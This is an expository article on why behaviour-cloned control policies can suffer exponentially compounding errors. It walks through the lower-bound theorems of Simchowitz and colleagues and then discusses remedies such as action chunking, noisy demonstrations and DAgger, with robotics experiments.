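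Control theory has a related tool, the *gap metric* of Zames and El-Sakkary (1981), which measures how far one controller can stabilise two different systems. Doing nothing stabilises both systems in this pair, so a common controller exists. The conflict arises only because the learner's policy must also agree with the experts on the second axis, and Simchowitz and colleagues identify this requirement as the difference from the gap metric.

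The agreement must be close, but how close depends on how sharply the policy can react. Take the policy

K̂ = [−0.3, −0.7; −5, 0]

This policy stabilises both systems, with largest eigenvalues of about 0.87 and 0.90 in absolute value, although its action on the second axis differs from the experts' by only 0.05|q|. It responds to a displacement p with a push of −5p along the second axis. This restores the pull on p through the small part of the term 0.75q that the policy leaves uncancelled. A smaller deviation from the experts would need a stronger push. If the policy's Lipschitz constant is limited, a learner can therefore stop the exponential growth only by deviating from the demonstrations by at least a fixed amount, which more data does not reduce.

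## How the imitation lower bound is proved

Simchowitz and colleagues add a non-linear problem to the two linear systems. The problem is to learn a smooth function that no learner can recover exactly from finitely many demonstrations. The learner's error on this function becomes a displacement along the first axis, and an escape argument like the one for saddle points shows how large that displacement grows.

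### The two theorems

The theorems are about *simple policies*. A simple policy is memoryless, so its action depends only on the current state. The action is a mean plus random noise, which has the same distribution in every state and may be zero. The mean is an L-Lipschitz function of the state, with second derivatives of at most M. Smooth deterministic policies are simple, as are Gaussian policies with a smooth mean and a fixed covariance.

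Let k ≥ 1 and s ≥ 2 be whole numbers, and let ε_n = n^(−s/k), where n is the number of demonstrations. By Theorem 1, there is a family of imitation problems with k + 2 state variables and as many action variables. Every expert in the family is smooth and deterministic, and every system is smooth and exponentially stable, both alone and with its expert. For all n ≥ 1 and H ≥ 2:

- some algorithm has an expected expert-distribution error of at most C₁ε_n on every problem in the family;
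- for every algorithm that returns simple policies, the family contains a problem on which the expected execution error is at least C₂ · min(1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²)).

The constants C₁ and C₂ depend only on k and s, and the whole family shares one cost function. The algorithm in the first statement can return simple policies, so such policies can fit the expert's data well enough, but problems arise when they control the system.

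For s = k = 2 and n = 10,000, ε_n is 0.0001. The factor 1.05^H reaches 10,000 after about 189 steps, which cancels the benefit of the 10,000 demonstrations if we ignore constants and the cap 1/(ML²). Ten times as many demonstrations would make ε_n ten times smaller, but 1.05^H grows tenfold in about another 47 steps. To keep 1.05^H ε_n from exceeding 1 over 500 steps, the learner would need about 39 billion demonstrations.

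The cap can stop this growth early. The two linear experts have Lipschitz constants of about 1.8 and 1.2, so L = 2 allows either. With L = 2 and M = 1, the cap is ¼ and the bound stops growing after about 160 steps. With L = M = 10, the cap is 0.001 and the bound stops growing after 47 steps. But the cap does not depend on n, so over a long enough horizon the guaranteed execution error stays at C₂/(ML²), even though more data makes the expert-distribution error as small as we like. Simchowitz and colleagues do not compute C₁ and C₂, so these figures show how the bound scales, not when a real robot would fail.

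Theorem 2 shows that the learner's cost is large with constant probability, not just on average because of a few disastrous runs. Every expert run in the family costs zero, but for every algorithm that returns simple policies, there is a problem on which the learner's run costs at least C₃ · min(1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²)) with probability at least C₄. This probability is over the randomness of the demonstrations, the algorithm and the run, and C₃ and C₄ again depend only on k and s. The second part of Theorem 1 follows, because a non-negative cost that is at least c with probability at least C₄ has a mean of at least C₄c.

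### What the demonstrations leave open

Write a state as (p, q, y), where p and q are the two coordinates of the linear pair and y is a vector of k further numbers. Near the origin, p and q follow one of the two linear systems, with the matching expert. The next value of y is simply the corresponding part of the action. Around a point y = c, three units from the origin, lies a separate region where the expert's action depends on an unknown function g. Each problem in the family has three hidden ingredients:

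| Hidden ingredient | What it determines | What the demonstrations reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth function g | The expert's first action from starts near c | Its exact value at about n/2 random points |
| An index i, 1 or 2 | Which linear system and expert apply | Nothing |
| A sign ω, +1 or −1 | How the system responds to a wrong first action | Nothing |

Half of all runs begin at a *regression start* (0, 0, c + z), where z is a random point in the k-dimensional unit ball. In this state, the expert chooses an action that is τg(z) in the p direction, for a small constant τ, and zero in all other directions. The dynamics cancel this action exactly, so the next state is the origin, and the expert stays there.

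The other half begin at a *linear start*, within a small distance Δ of the origin and with p = 0. Both linear experts take the same action there, and both systems move to the origin in one step. All the information in a demonstration is therefore in its first step. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that even infinitely long recordings would not help the learner.

### A first error that noiseless data cannot remove

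At a regression start, the learner has to predict g(z) from exact values of g at other points. The proof allows every g whose derivatives up to order s are at most 1. If it allowed only linear g, k + 1 points in general position would determine g.

The proof that an error must remain uses disjoint cells of radius h = n^(−1/k) in the unit ball, which has room for a constant fraction of n such cells. In each cell, a coin toss decides whether g has a small bump or is zero. A bump of width h and height of order h^s is allowed because its j-th derivative is of order h^(s−j), which is bounded for j ≤ s. A random point lands in a given cell with probability h^k = 1/n, so even if all n demonstrations were regression starts, they would all miss that cell with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. The learner then has no information about that cell's coin toss, so whatever it predicts at the cell's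 centre is wrong by at least half the bump's height with probability at least ½.

The error is therefore of order h^s = n^(−s/k) = ε_n for a constant share of new starts. For s = k = 2 and n = 10,000, the cells have radius 0.01 and the bumps have height of order 0.0001. A known result on recovering smooth functions from random samples shows that the rate ε_n is attainable. The exponent s/k can be any positive rational number, so we can set the difficulty of the prediction problem separately from the instability.

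The regression bound also applies to imitation, because we can use any imitation algorithm to do regression. We turn each sample (z, g(z)) into a demonstration that starts at (0, 0, c + z), takes the action τg(z) in the p direction, and then stays at the origin. We can generate the demonstrations from linear starts ourselves, since they are the same for every problem in the family. We then run the imitation algorithm, take its mean action at each regression start, and divide the p component by τ to estimate g. An imitation algorithm that predicted the expert's first action too well would therefore give a better estimate of g than the regression bound allows.

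The reduction also works in reverse, since any estimate of g yields a policy. The set of allowed functions is convex, so replacing an estimate with the nearest allowed function never increases its mean squared error. A *proper* algorithm, which always returns one of the family's own expert policies, can therefore match the best possible expert-distribution error. But it has to pick one of the two linear experts without evidence for either, and the wrong choice makes the system unstable.

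### Fixing the policy's Jacobian in all directions but one

A learner may return a policy that isn't one of the experts, so the proof has to cover every simple policy. It uses the linear starts to do this. They contain no information about g, i or ω, but the learned policy also has to run from them, and the cost function penalizes any difference between the policy's actions and the expert's.

Over a ball of radius Δ, a function with second derivatives of at most M differs from its linear approximation by at most ½MΔ². Suppose the learner's actions also match the expert's to within ½MΔ² from most linear starts. Then, at most points of the ball, the learner's linear approximation is within order MΔ² of the expert's linear rule. The difference between the two is itself linear, and a linear function can be this small at most points only if its coefficients are small. In d = k + 2 dimensions,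 a random point of the ball has a component of about Δ/√d along any given direction. The Jacobian of the learner's mean at the origin therefore agrees with the expert's up to an error of 6MΔ√d in every direction except p. No start is displaced along p, so matching the expert's actions doesn't constrain the learner's response to p.

The same conflict arises as in the linear case. Whatever the response to p, the multiplier for displacements in p has absolute value at least about 1.1875 in one or both systems. The learned policy is therefore unstable at the origin for at least one value of i.

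The agreement has to be close because a small deviation and a strong push can together stabilise both systems, as in the example at the end of the previous section. A policy can turn a displacement in p into a push in the other coordinates that is up to L times as large. A deviation of size r feeds part of this push back into p, and if rL is large enough, the feedback can cancel the growth. To prevent this, 6MΔ√d must be at most a small constant divided by L, so the proof takes Δ of order 1/(ML√d).

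This choice produces the cap in the theorem. A learner can avoid the instability only by deviating from the expert by more than ½MΔ², which is of order 1/(ML²d), in a constant fraction of its runs. The cost function penalizes this deviation directly. Since d = k + 2, the constant C₂ can absorb it. The starting distribution and the cost depend on L and M because Δ does. The proof therefore builds a separate family for each pair of limits L and M, although the theorem's wording suggests that a single family works for all pairs.

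### A hidden sign instead of a second start

The first error now has to start the growth. Suppose that at a regression start the learner's action has the p component τg(z) + e, where e is its error. If the action is not too large, the next value of p is

(1 − ωτ)e

For the expert, e is zero, so its runs do not depend on the hidden sign ω. For the learner with τ = 0.1, the next p is 0.9e if ω = +1 and 1.1e if ω = −1. The two possible next states differ only in p, by 2τ|e|.

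One displaced state would not be enough, because a learned policy can have a small non-zero action at the origin that holds the state in place. Take system 1 with the multiplier 1.1875, and let e = 10⁻⁵. If the policy also adds −1.6875 × 10⁻⁶ to p at every step, then p = 9 × 10⁻⁶ is an unstable fixed point. With ω = +1, the run starts exactly at this point and never moves. With ω = −1, it starts 2 × 10⁻⁶ away, and after 70 steps it is about 0.34 away. A learner is unlikely to produce this coincidence for all regression starts, since e varies with z and is not given to the learner, but the hidden sign means the proof does not have to rule it out.

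The sign plays the same role as the second starting point in the saddle proof of Jin and colleagues. In that proof, both starting points lie in the perturbation ball, and at most one of them can be stuck. In the imitation proof, the two states belong to different problems, one for each sign, and a policy that does well on one problem must do badly on the other. The learner has the same policy in both problems because the demonstrations are the same. The dynamics are also the same from the second step on, because ω matters only near c.

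The two proofs also use the growth estimate in opposite directions. Jin and colleagues start from a limit on how far apart the runs can get and work out how small the initial gap must have been. In the imitation proof, the regression problem determines the initial gap, and the growth estimate gives its size after H steps.

### From a growing gap to a large cost

Simchowitz and colleagues extend the growth estimate from the saddle proof to maps whose Jacobian is not symmetric. Here it shows that either the gap along p grows by a factor of at least 17/16 per step, or one of the runs moves a distance of order 1/(LM) away from the origin.

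The factor 17/16 = 1.0625 is well below the multiplier 1.1875. Simchowitz and colleagues use the weaker bound of 1.125 on the multiplier, and allow half of the growth above 1 to be lost to the curvature of the policy and to feedback from other coordinates. Theorem 1 rounds the result down to 1.05. (The paper sets the parameter μ of the linear pair to ¼ at this point, but its constants fit μ = ½, the value used here. The rate of 1.05 holds for both.)

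If the gap grows, at least one run ends with |p| at least half the gap. The cost function includes a multiple of |p|, so that run has a high cost.

If a run moves far from the origin instead, its cost is high for another reason. Near the origin, the cost function also penalizes actions that differ from the linear experts' rules, so the actions in a run with very low cost must be almost identical to the expert's. Since the system is exponentially stable with its expert, such a run stays close to the origin.

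The argument covers every simple policy. If the policy often deviates from the expert at linear starts, its cost is on the order of the cap. Otherwise, its Jacobian is fixed in every direction except p, and for any regression start, at least one of the four combinations of i and ω gives a cost on the order of min((17/16)^H τ|e|, 1/(ML²)).

The learner cannot adapt to the combination because the demonstrations are the same for all four. If we draw i and ω at random after training, a regression start with an error of size |e| leads to this cost with probability at least ¼. Half of all starts are regression starts, and a constant fraction of those have an error of order τε_n, so the overall probability of a large cost is at least a constant. For at least one fixed combination, this probability is at least the average, and that combination gives the problem needed for the theorem.

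### Why adding noise does not help

A simple policy may add noise to its actions, and noise is what rescues gradient descent at a saddle. Here it makes no difference to the gap. Write the action at step t as m(x_t) + ζ_t, where m is the policy's mean and ζ_t is the noise. Since the distribution of ζ_t does not depend on the state, we can give both runs the same noise at every step. Each run on its own still behaves exactly like a run of the policy. With A as the matrix of the linear system, the difference between the runs is

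x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1} = A(x_t − x′_t) + m(x_t) − m(x′_t)

The noise cancels because it moves both runs by the same amount, so it can neither close the gap between them nor slow its growth as long as both stay near the origin.

In their 2019 proof for gradient descent with noise at every step, Jin and colleagues also paired two runs, but they gave them opposite noise along the escape direction because the noise had to create the gap between the runs. In the imitation proof, the gap comes from ω, so identical noise is the better choice.

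The same pairing handles noise at the linear starts. If the learner's actions are close to the expert's at two starts, subtracting one action from the other leaves only the difference between the two means. The subtraction also removes any constant offset in the policy.

If the noise depends on the state, it might not cancel. The next section covers policies with state-dependent noise, as well as policies with memory or a non-smooth mean.

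### Joining the two regions smoothly

The problems follow one formula near the origin and another near c. If the dynamics or the expert jumped between the two, the jump might cause the error growth. To avoid this, Simchowitz and colleagues use a *bump function*, which equals 1 within distance 1 of its centre, equals 0 beyond distance 2, and has derivatives of every order. The bounds on these derivatives do not depend on the dimension.

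The proof multiplies every term that contains g or ω by a bump function centred at c. It equals 1 at every regression start. Since c is three units from the origin, the bump function equals 0 throughout the unit ball around the origin, so the dynamics there are exactly linear.

The additional terms could destroy the stability stated in the theorem, so each has a small factor τ. The Jacobian of the dynamics then differs from a stable matrix by at most a multiple of τ everywhere in the state space. If powers of the stable matrix shrink like Cρᵗ, products of t matrices within a distance δ of it shrink at least as fast as C(ρ + Cδ)ᵗ. For small enough τ, ρ + Cδ is below 1, so every system in the family is exponentially stable on the whole space.

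The term with ω contains the product of the action and the bump function around c. The derivative of this product with respect to the state would grow without limit for large actions, so another bump function, which depends on the action, makes the term zero when the action is large.

### Why rare errors would not be enough

Some difficult regression problems would not work in the first step. Suppose the possible inputs are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the j-th with probability proportional to 1/j², and each has an arbitrary label of +1 or −1. After 10,000 examples, a learner has seen the label of all but about 0.7% of new inputs. For the rest, it can do no better than predict 0, which is off by 1. The average error is small but not zero, and it falls as n grows, just as in the problem with smooth functions.

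But instability cannot amplify these errors much, because the cost of a single step is at most 1 and an error of size 1 is already at that limit. Over H steps, such errors add at most 0.007H to the expected cost, which is linear in the horizon, not exponential. By contrast, an error of 0.0001 in a constant share of runs can grow by a factor of 10,000 before it reaches the limit.

Simchowitz and colleagues therefore require that errors of order ε_n occur with a probability that does not shrink as n grows, and they call such regression problems *typical*. The coin tosses in separate cells guarantee that smooth functions meet this requirement. For a given k, the share of new starts that land in an empty cell stays above a constant as n grows, although the bumps become lower and narrower. The more detailed version of Theorem 1 applies to any typical problem whose functions are smooth and bounded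 and form a convex set.

### Which algorithms the bound covers

The proof uses the learned policy but not the procedure that produced it. It therefore covers behaviour cloning with any loss function or optimiser, as long as the result is a simple policy. It also covers inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the expert's goals from its behaviour and then optimises for them, provided the learner does not interact with the system after seeing the demonstrations.

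The lower bound also applies to offline reinforcement learning, which tries to find a low-cost policy from recorded data. The recorded costs don't help the learner, because every expert run has zero cost. Even the full formula for the cost would not help, since it is the same for the whole family and treats the two linear experts alike. The bound also holds if the learner knows the distribution of starting states.

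The systems are not hard to steer either, since a single action of moderate size can take a system from any state to any other. So the learner's only difficulty is that it doesn't know which system it is controlling.

The argument depends on the learner not knowing i. A learner that knew i could combine its estimate of g with the correct linear expert. It would still make the first error, but its next step would remove the displacement completely, so the execution error would be of order ε_n for any horizon.

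A single step of interaction from a state displaced along p would reveal i. The theorem therefore has to exclude methods that try out actions on the system, such as those that alternate between inferring the expert's goals and testing a policy.

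## Which policies and data avoid the exponential error

The lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to policies that have a smooth mean, no memory, and noise that does not depend on the state. If any one of these conditions is dropped, some policy avoids the exponential growth of error in their construction. Better demonstrations can also prevent this growth, even if the policy stays simple.

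### Three rules for an unknown sign

A one-dimensional system is enough to show how such policies work:

x_{t+1} = ξρx_t + u_t

The learner knows the growth factor ρ > 1 but not the sign ξ, which is +1 or −1. (In the definition of exponential stability, ρ was a decay factor below 1.) The state x corresponds to the displacement along the first axis in the linear pair, once the learner has copied the expert in every other direction. The state starts at a small error ε, and the learner has to keep it small.

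Near zero, a smooth deterministic policy is approximately u = kx plus a constant. Each step then multiplies the gap between two runs by k + ρ or k − ρ, depending on the sign. At least one of these factors is always ρ or more in absolute value. With ρ = 1.2, an error of 0.0001 can grow to 1 in 51 steps.

A policy that depends on the time step can choose −ρx at odd steps and ρx at even steps. One of these actions cancels ξρx, and the other multiplies |x| by 2ρ. So x is zero after at most two steps, and |x| never exceeds 2ρε, which is 0.00024 in the example. A policy with memory doesn't need the value of ρ. After the first step it can compute ξρ as (x₂ − u₁)/x₁ and cancel the displacement from then on, which control engineers call adaptive control.

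A policy without a clock or memory can choose ρx or −ρx at random, each with probability ½. Simchowitz and colleagues call this rule the benevolent Gambler's Ruin, after a gambler who stakes everything on every bet and soon goes broke. After t steps, x is non-zero with probability 2^(−t), and its size is then (2ρ)^t ε. The average size, ρ^t ε, still grows exponentially. But if a step can cost at most 1, the average cost is

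2^(−t) · min{1, (2ρ)^t ε} = min{2^(−t), ρ^t ε}

The term 2^(−t) falls with time and ρ^t ε rises. They are equal at t = ln(1/ε)/ln(2ρ), so the average cost never exceeds

ε^p, with p = ln 2/ln(2ρ)

The paper misprints this exponent. As a check, p tends to 1 as ρ tends to 1, which makes sense because the average displacement then stops growing.

For ρ = 1.2, p is about 0.79. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.00068, and the average cost peaks at 0.00062 after ten steps. Only about one run in 2,000 reaches the maximum cost. But better data helps less than usual, because reducing the bound tenfold requires an initial error about 18 times smaller.

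A deterministic policy without memory can also succeed if it can change abruptly. One such policy divides the sizes of x into bands that each span a factor of (2ρ)², or 5.76 in the example. The first band runs from 1 down to 0.17, the second from 0.17 down to 0.03, and so on towards zero. The policy chooses ρx in every other band and −ρx in the rest. A wrong action multiplies |x| by 2ρ, so after at most two wrong actions x is in the next larger band, where the policy makes the opposite choice and brings x to zero. The displacement therefore grows at most 5.76-fold.

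This policy jumps at every boundary, and the boundaries accumulate at zero. Smoothing the jumps near x requires second derivatives of order 1/|x|. A policy whose second derivatives are at most M can therefore use this rule only when |x| is above about 1/M. This threshold is consistent with the cap of 1/(ML²) in Theorem 1, which also shrinks as M grows.

In the linear pair, a policy can alternate between a = −1.5 and a = 0.875. In each system, one value removes the displacement along the first axis and the other multiplies it by 2.375 in absolute value. For the full construction, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that policies which alternate, execute three actions at a time, or switch abruptly can reduce the execution error to order ε_{n/3}, apart from an exponentially small term. With random choices, the error is of order ε_{n/3}^(1−q) for some fixed q between 0 and 1. However, they designed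 these policies knowing both candidate systems. The demonstrations contain no displaced states, so nothing in them would lead an ordinary learner to such a policy.

### Noise that depends on the state

The random rule's mean is always zero, and therefore smooth, but its noise grows with the displacement. Theorem 3 covers this rule and many other random policies with smooth means, provided their noise meets one condition. For any two states, we must be able to pair the policy's random actions so that their difference, along any direction, is at least α standard deviations from its mean with probability at least q. This condition excludes policies that use rare, enormous actions to make an abrupt policy look smooth on average. It allows Gaussian noise whose covariance depends on the state, and random choices among a few smooth deterministic policies.

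For the same problems as in Theorem 1 and large enough n, the root-mean-square cost of such a policy is at least a constant times

min{1.05^H ε_n, ε_n^(1−c)}

where c > 0 depends only on α and q. The exponential growth therefore stops at a level that shrinks as n grows, although more slowly than ε_n. For simple policies, the corresponding cap doesn't shrink at all.

The root mean square gives much more weight to rare failures than the average does. In the example above, the random rule's root-mean-square cost peaks at about 0.022, roughly 36 times the peak of its average cost. Simchowitz and colleagues suspect that a sharper analysis would give the same bound for the average cost.

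### Experiments on the constructed system

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained neural networks on a version of their construction with four state variables. They used 8,192 demonstrations and tested runs of up to 32 steps. For each method, they trained with five random seeds, tested 16 starting points per seed, and measured the largest displacement along the first axis.

During training, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the execution cost rose, so selecting the network with the lowest validation error would have meant selecting one of the worst to run. *Diffusion policies*, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random vector, did better than plain behaviour cloning. Executing chunks of four or eight actions at a time improved them further. Robotics researchers usually justify diffusion policies by their ability to represent several ways of doing a task,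 but the expert here had only one.

Purely random actions did better than every learned policy. They caused larger errors at first, but these did not build up because the system is stable without control. The measure favors random actions because it ignores the other coordinates, where they fail to imitate the expert.

The experiments used a milder version of the linear pair, with μ = 1/8. In the system tested, a policy that matches the demonstrations but doesn't react to displacements along the first axis multiplies them by 1.125 per step, or about 43-fold over 32 steps. The results confirm that ordinary training can produce the predicted instability, but the experiments tested this only on a system built for the purpose.

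### Why executing chunks of actions can help

A policy that executes actions in chunks observes the state only at the start of each chunk. Most of its actions therefore depend on an earlier state, so the lower bound for memoryless policies does not apply. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that long enough chunks remove the error's dependence on the horizon if the system is exponentially stable on its own. The chunks must be the actions that some L-Lipschitz policy would take in a simulated system that it stabilises, though that system need not resemble the real one.

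To see why this works, suppose two runs begin a chunk a distance δ apart, and let C and ρ < 1 again be the constants of exponential stability. In the simulation, the two states approach each other, so the i-th planned actions differ by at most LCρ^(i−1)δ. In the real system, the effects of the initial gap and of these differences also die out, because no feedback amplifies them before the chunk ends. After ℓ steps the gap is at most

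(Cρ^ℓ + ℓLC²ρ^(ℓ−1))δ

Once this is smaller than δ, the runs get closer with every chunk. For C = 2 and L = 1, six steps are enough if ρ = 0.5, and 52 if ρ = 0.9.

The policy has to both predict the chunk and execute it. If it predicts many actions but executes only the first before its next observation, it is still memoryless and the lower bound still applies. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on tool hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm must insert parts precisely, using 100 demonstrations from a deterministic expert. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while training the policy to predict further ahead had only a small and temporary effect.

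Chunks suit robot arms because the policy usually chooses a target position for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there, making small errors shrink over time. Executing chunks made performance much worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller.

### Unstable systems

If the system may be unstable on its own, no choice of policy is enough. Theorem 4 gives a family of such systems, each with an expert that corrects any displacement in one step. For every algorithm that learns only from the expert's runs, the family contains a problem with an expected execution error of at least

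C₂ · min{2^H ε_n, 1}

The policy may have memory, use any kind of randomness and change abruptly. The bound holds for horizons H up to ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of state variables.

As in Theorem 1, the learner's first action contains an error that the demonstrations cannot remove. After that, the displacement x_t from the expert's path follows

x_{t+1} = ρO_t x_t + u_t

where ρ > 1 and O_t is a random rotation or reflection. The path passes through a new region of the state space at every step, so each step can have its own matrix O_t even though the dynamics do not change with time. All demonstrations stay exactly on the path from the second step on, where x_t = 0, and therefore reveal nothing about these matrices.

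A learner that has left the path knows x_t but not the direction of O_t x_t. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any action the learner might choose, so the action cancels very little of the displacement. Each step multiplies the displacement by at least √ρ, except with probability at most

e^(−d(1 − 1/ρ)²/2)

For ρ = 4, the displacement therefore at least doubles in nearly every step. With 20 state variables, the probability that it at least doubles in every step of a 138-step run is at least ½. With 40 variables, the same bound holds for a run of about 38,000 steps. So the number of variables needs to grow only logarithmically with the run length H.

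Memory does not help because every step has a new matrix. In one dimension, the matrix is a sign, and a random guess cancels the displacement half the time. The proof follows a single run and does not use the escape argument from saddle points.

### Demonstrations that cover nearby states

Theorem 5 gives a condition on the data under which plain behaviour cloning works, even if the system is unstable on its own. At every step after the first, the expert's state must have a probability density whose logarithm changes at a bounded rate on some convex region. The state must also be well inside this region, except with a small probability ν. If the expert stabilises the system, both policies are smooth and bounded, and the expert-distribution error is small enough, the execution error is at most of order

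H · (expert-distribution error + √ν)

The proof first uses the density to show that the learner's error is also small, on average, at states slightly off the expert's path. Because the policies are smooth, a small average error implies a small error everywhere in a ball around most of the expert's states.

The expert's stability then keeps the learner inside that ball. Suppose that within a distance r of the expert's path, the learner's action is within (1 − ρ)r/C of the expert's. While the learner stays within r, its run is the same as an expert run with disturbances of at most this size. Such disturbances cannot move the state further than r from the path, so the learner never leaves the ball. For C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and r = 0.1, an action error of up to 0.005 is small enough.

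The demonstrations in the lower-bound constructions have no such density. Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is in tension with a deterministic expert, which does not explore. They say it would be enough for the states to be spread out when pooled across all time steps. They also expect the result to extend to disturbed runs labeled with the correct actions, but leave the details to future work.

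Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a method that executes the expert's action with random noise added but records the action the expert intended. The expert then has to correct the resulting displacement, so the data include these corrections for the learner to imitate. In the construction behind Theorem 4, the expert responds to a displacement x with the action −ρO_t x, so d suitably displaced demonstrations would determine the matrix O_t.

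Their theorem assumes that half of the demonstrations are noisy and half are ordinary. If the system and policies are smooth and the expert stabilises the system, the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's runs, summed over the horizon, is at most of order

(H/σ²) · (squared action error on the mixed data)

where σ is the size of the noise. The noise does not have to move the state in every direction. Action errors enter the system in the same way as the noise, so the noise has the largest effect exactly where errors would grow most.

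Both the clean labels and the ordinary demonstrations matter. On HalfCheetah, large noise improved performance when the labels were clean, but recording the noisy actions as labels ruined it. Noisy runs alone cover too little of the expert's normal path. For some problems, this leaves a squared error of order σ⁴ unless the number of demonstrations is exponentially large.

Better labels alone do not remove the instability. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) also trains the learner on derivatives of the expert's actions. This gives a tighter bound on the action error, but the bound on the distance between the runs still contains the factor e^(βt) − 1, where β depends on the system. When this factor is large, halving the action error means the bound reaches a given size only about (ln 2)/β later.

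### Asking the expert for corrections

DAgger collects the expert's corrections in the states the learner reaches, so it needs a system on which an imperfect policy can safely run. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that one round of noisy demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies were so poor. Adding noise is not always practical either, for example in tasks that require great dexterity.

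DAgger did best on every task in an experiment in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) where the learner sees less of the state than the expert does. The results suggest that errors grow with the horizon mainly because the learner cannot represent the expert's behaviour, and less because it has too few samples. In the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, by contrast, the learner can represent the expert perfectly but has too little data to identify it.

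Corrections also matter when the expert makes random mistakes, because learning from recordings alone can then require exponentially many demonstrations. Sriraman and colleagues therefore argue for training on the learner's own runs.

### How much this explains about real robots

According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), the usual explanation for why chunks help in robotics is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this and other explanations in simulation and on real robots. They compared chunks with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step, as ordinary policies do, but base it on an observation from several steps earlier.

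The table gives success rates in per cent on two benchmarks of simulated manipulation tasks, Libero and Robomimic. The policies with random delay draw a new delay at every step.

| Tasks | Memoryless | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic, can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
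| Robomimic, square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic, transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic, tool hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay does about as well as chunks, so making fewer decisions cannot be the main benefit. On Robomimic, a fixed delay gives only part of the improvement, but a random delay gives most of it. Lazzati and colleagues explain this as an ensemble effect. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from several earlier observations, and using all these predictions makes it more robust than using just one.

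Part of the benefit of chunks comes from the way people give demonstrations. A person who opens a drawer may pause when the gripper reaches the handle. A memoryless policy cannot tell how long the pause has lasted, so it moves on at a random time. On Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the person's action better than the current observation did. The expert in the lower bound is memoryless, so the theorem doesn't account for this difficulty.

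Pauses are only part of the explanation. On several Libero tasks, the memoryless policy predicted the person's actions about as well as the delayed policies did, yet it succeeded much less often than chunking did. This suggests that its errors compound when it controls the robot.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that for systems and policies with Lipschitz constant 1, the loss of a memoryless policy can be of order 2^H ε, where ε is its action error. A delay of k steps or chunks of k actions reduces this to order (k + 1)^(H/k) ε, but for H = 100 and k = 20 the factor is still about 4 million. The growth is not exponential if the actions are target positions that the arm reaches almost exactly. The next state then nearly equals the action, so errors add up without being amplified, and the loss is only of order H²ε without a delay and H²ε/k with one.

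*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured this amplification directly in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At each of many states, Goyal changed one action by about the trained policy's typical error, then tracked the resulting displacement for up to 24 steps, either with the remaining actions fixed or with the policy choosing a new action at every step.

Most states gave no clear result. Among those that did, errors grew more often than they decayed when the remaining actions were fixed, and letting the policy react rarely turned growth into clear decay. This casts doubt on the chunking theorem's assumption that errors die out everywhere, and supports the idea that learned policies are bad at correcting their own errors.

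But the measured growth was much slower than in the lower bound. For the demonstrations of three Robomimic tasks, the median rates amount to growth of 24% to 50% over 24 steps, whereas a factor of 1.05 per step would give more than threefold growth. Most of the growth came early, so it may not continue over a whole task. Exponential stability also allows a temporary rise, as in system 1 of the linear pair.

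None of these experiments shows that real demonstrations hide the conflict behind the lower bound, in which two possible systems need opposite corrections. Human demonstrations probably contain some small mistakes and corrections, which would help a learner tell such systems apart. The best evidence that missing corrections matter for robot arms comes from the tool-hang task. When Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues trained on only 50 demonstrations, adding noise while the expert acted also improved the success rate, even though the low-level controller already made the arm stable.
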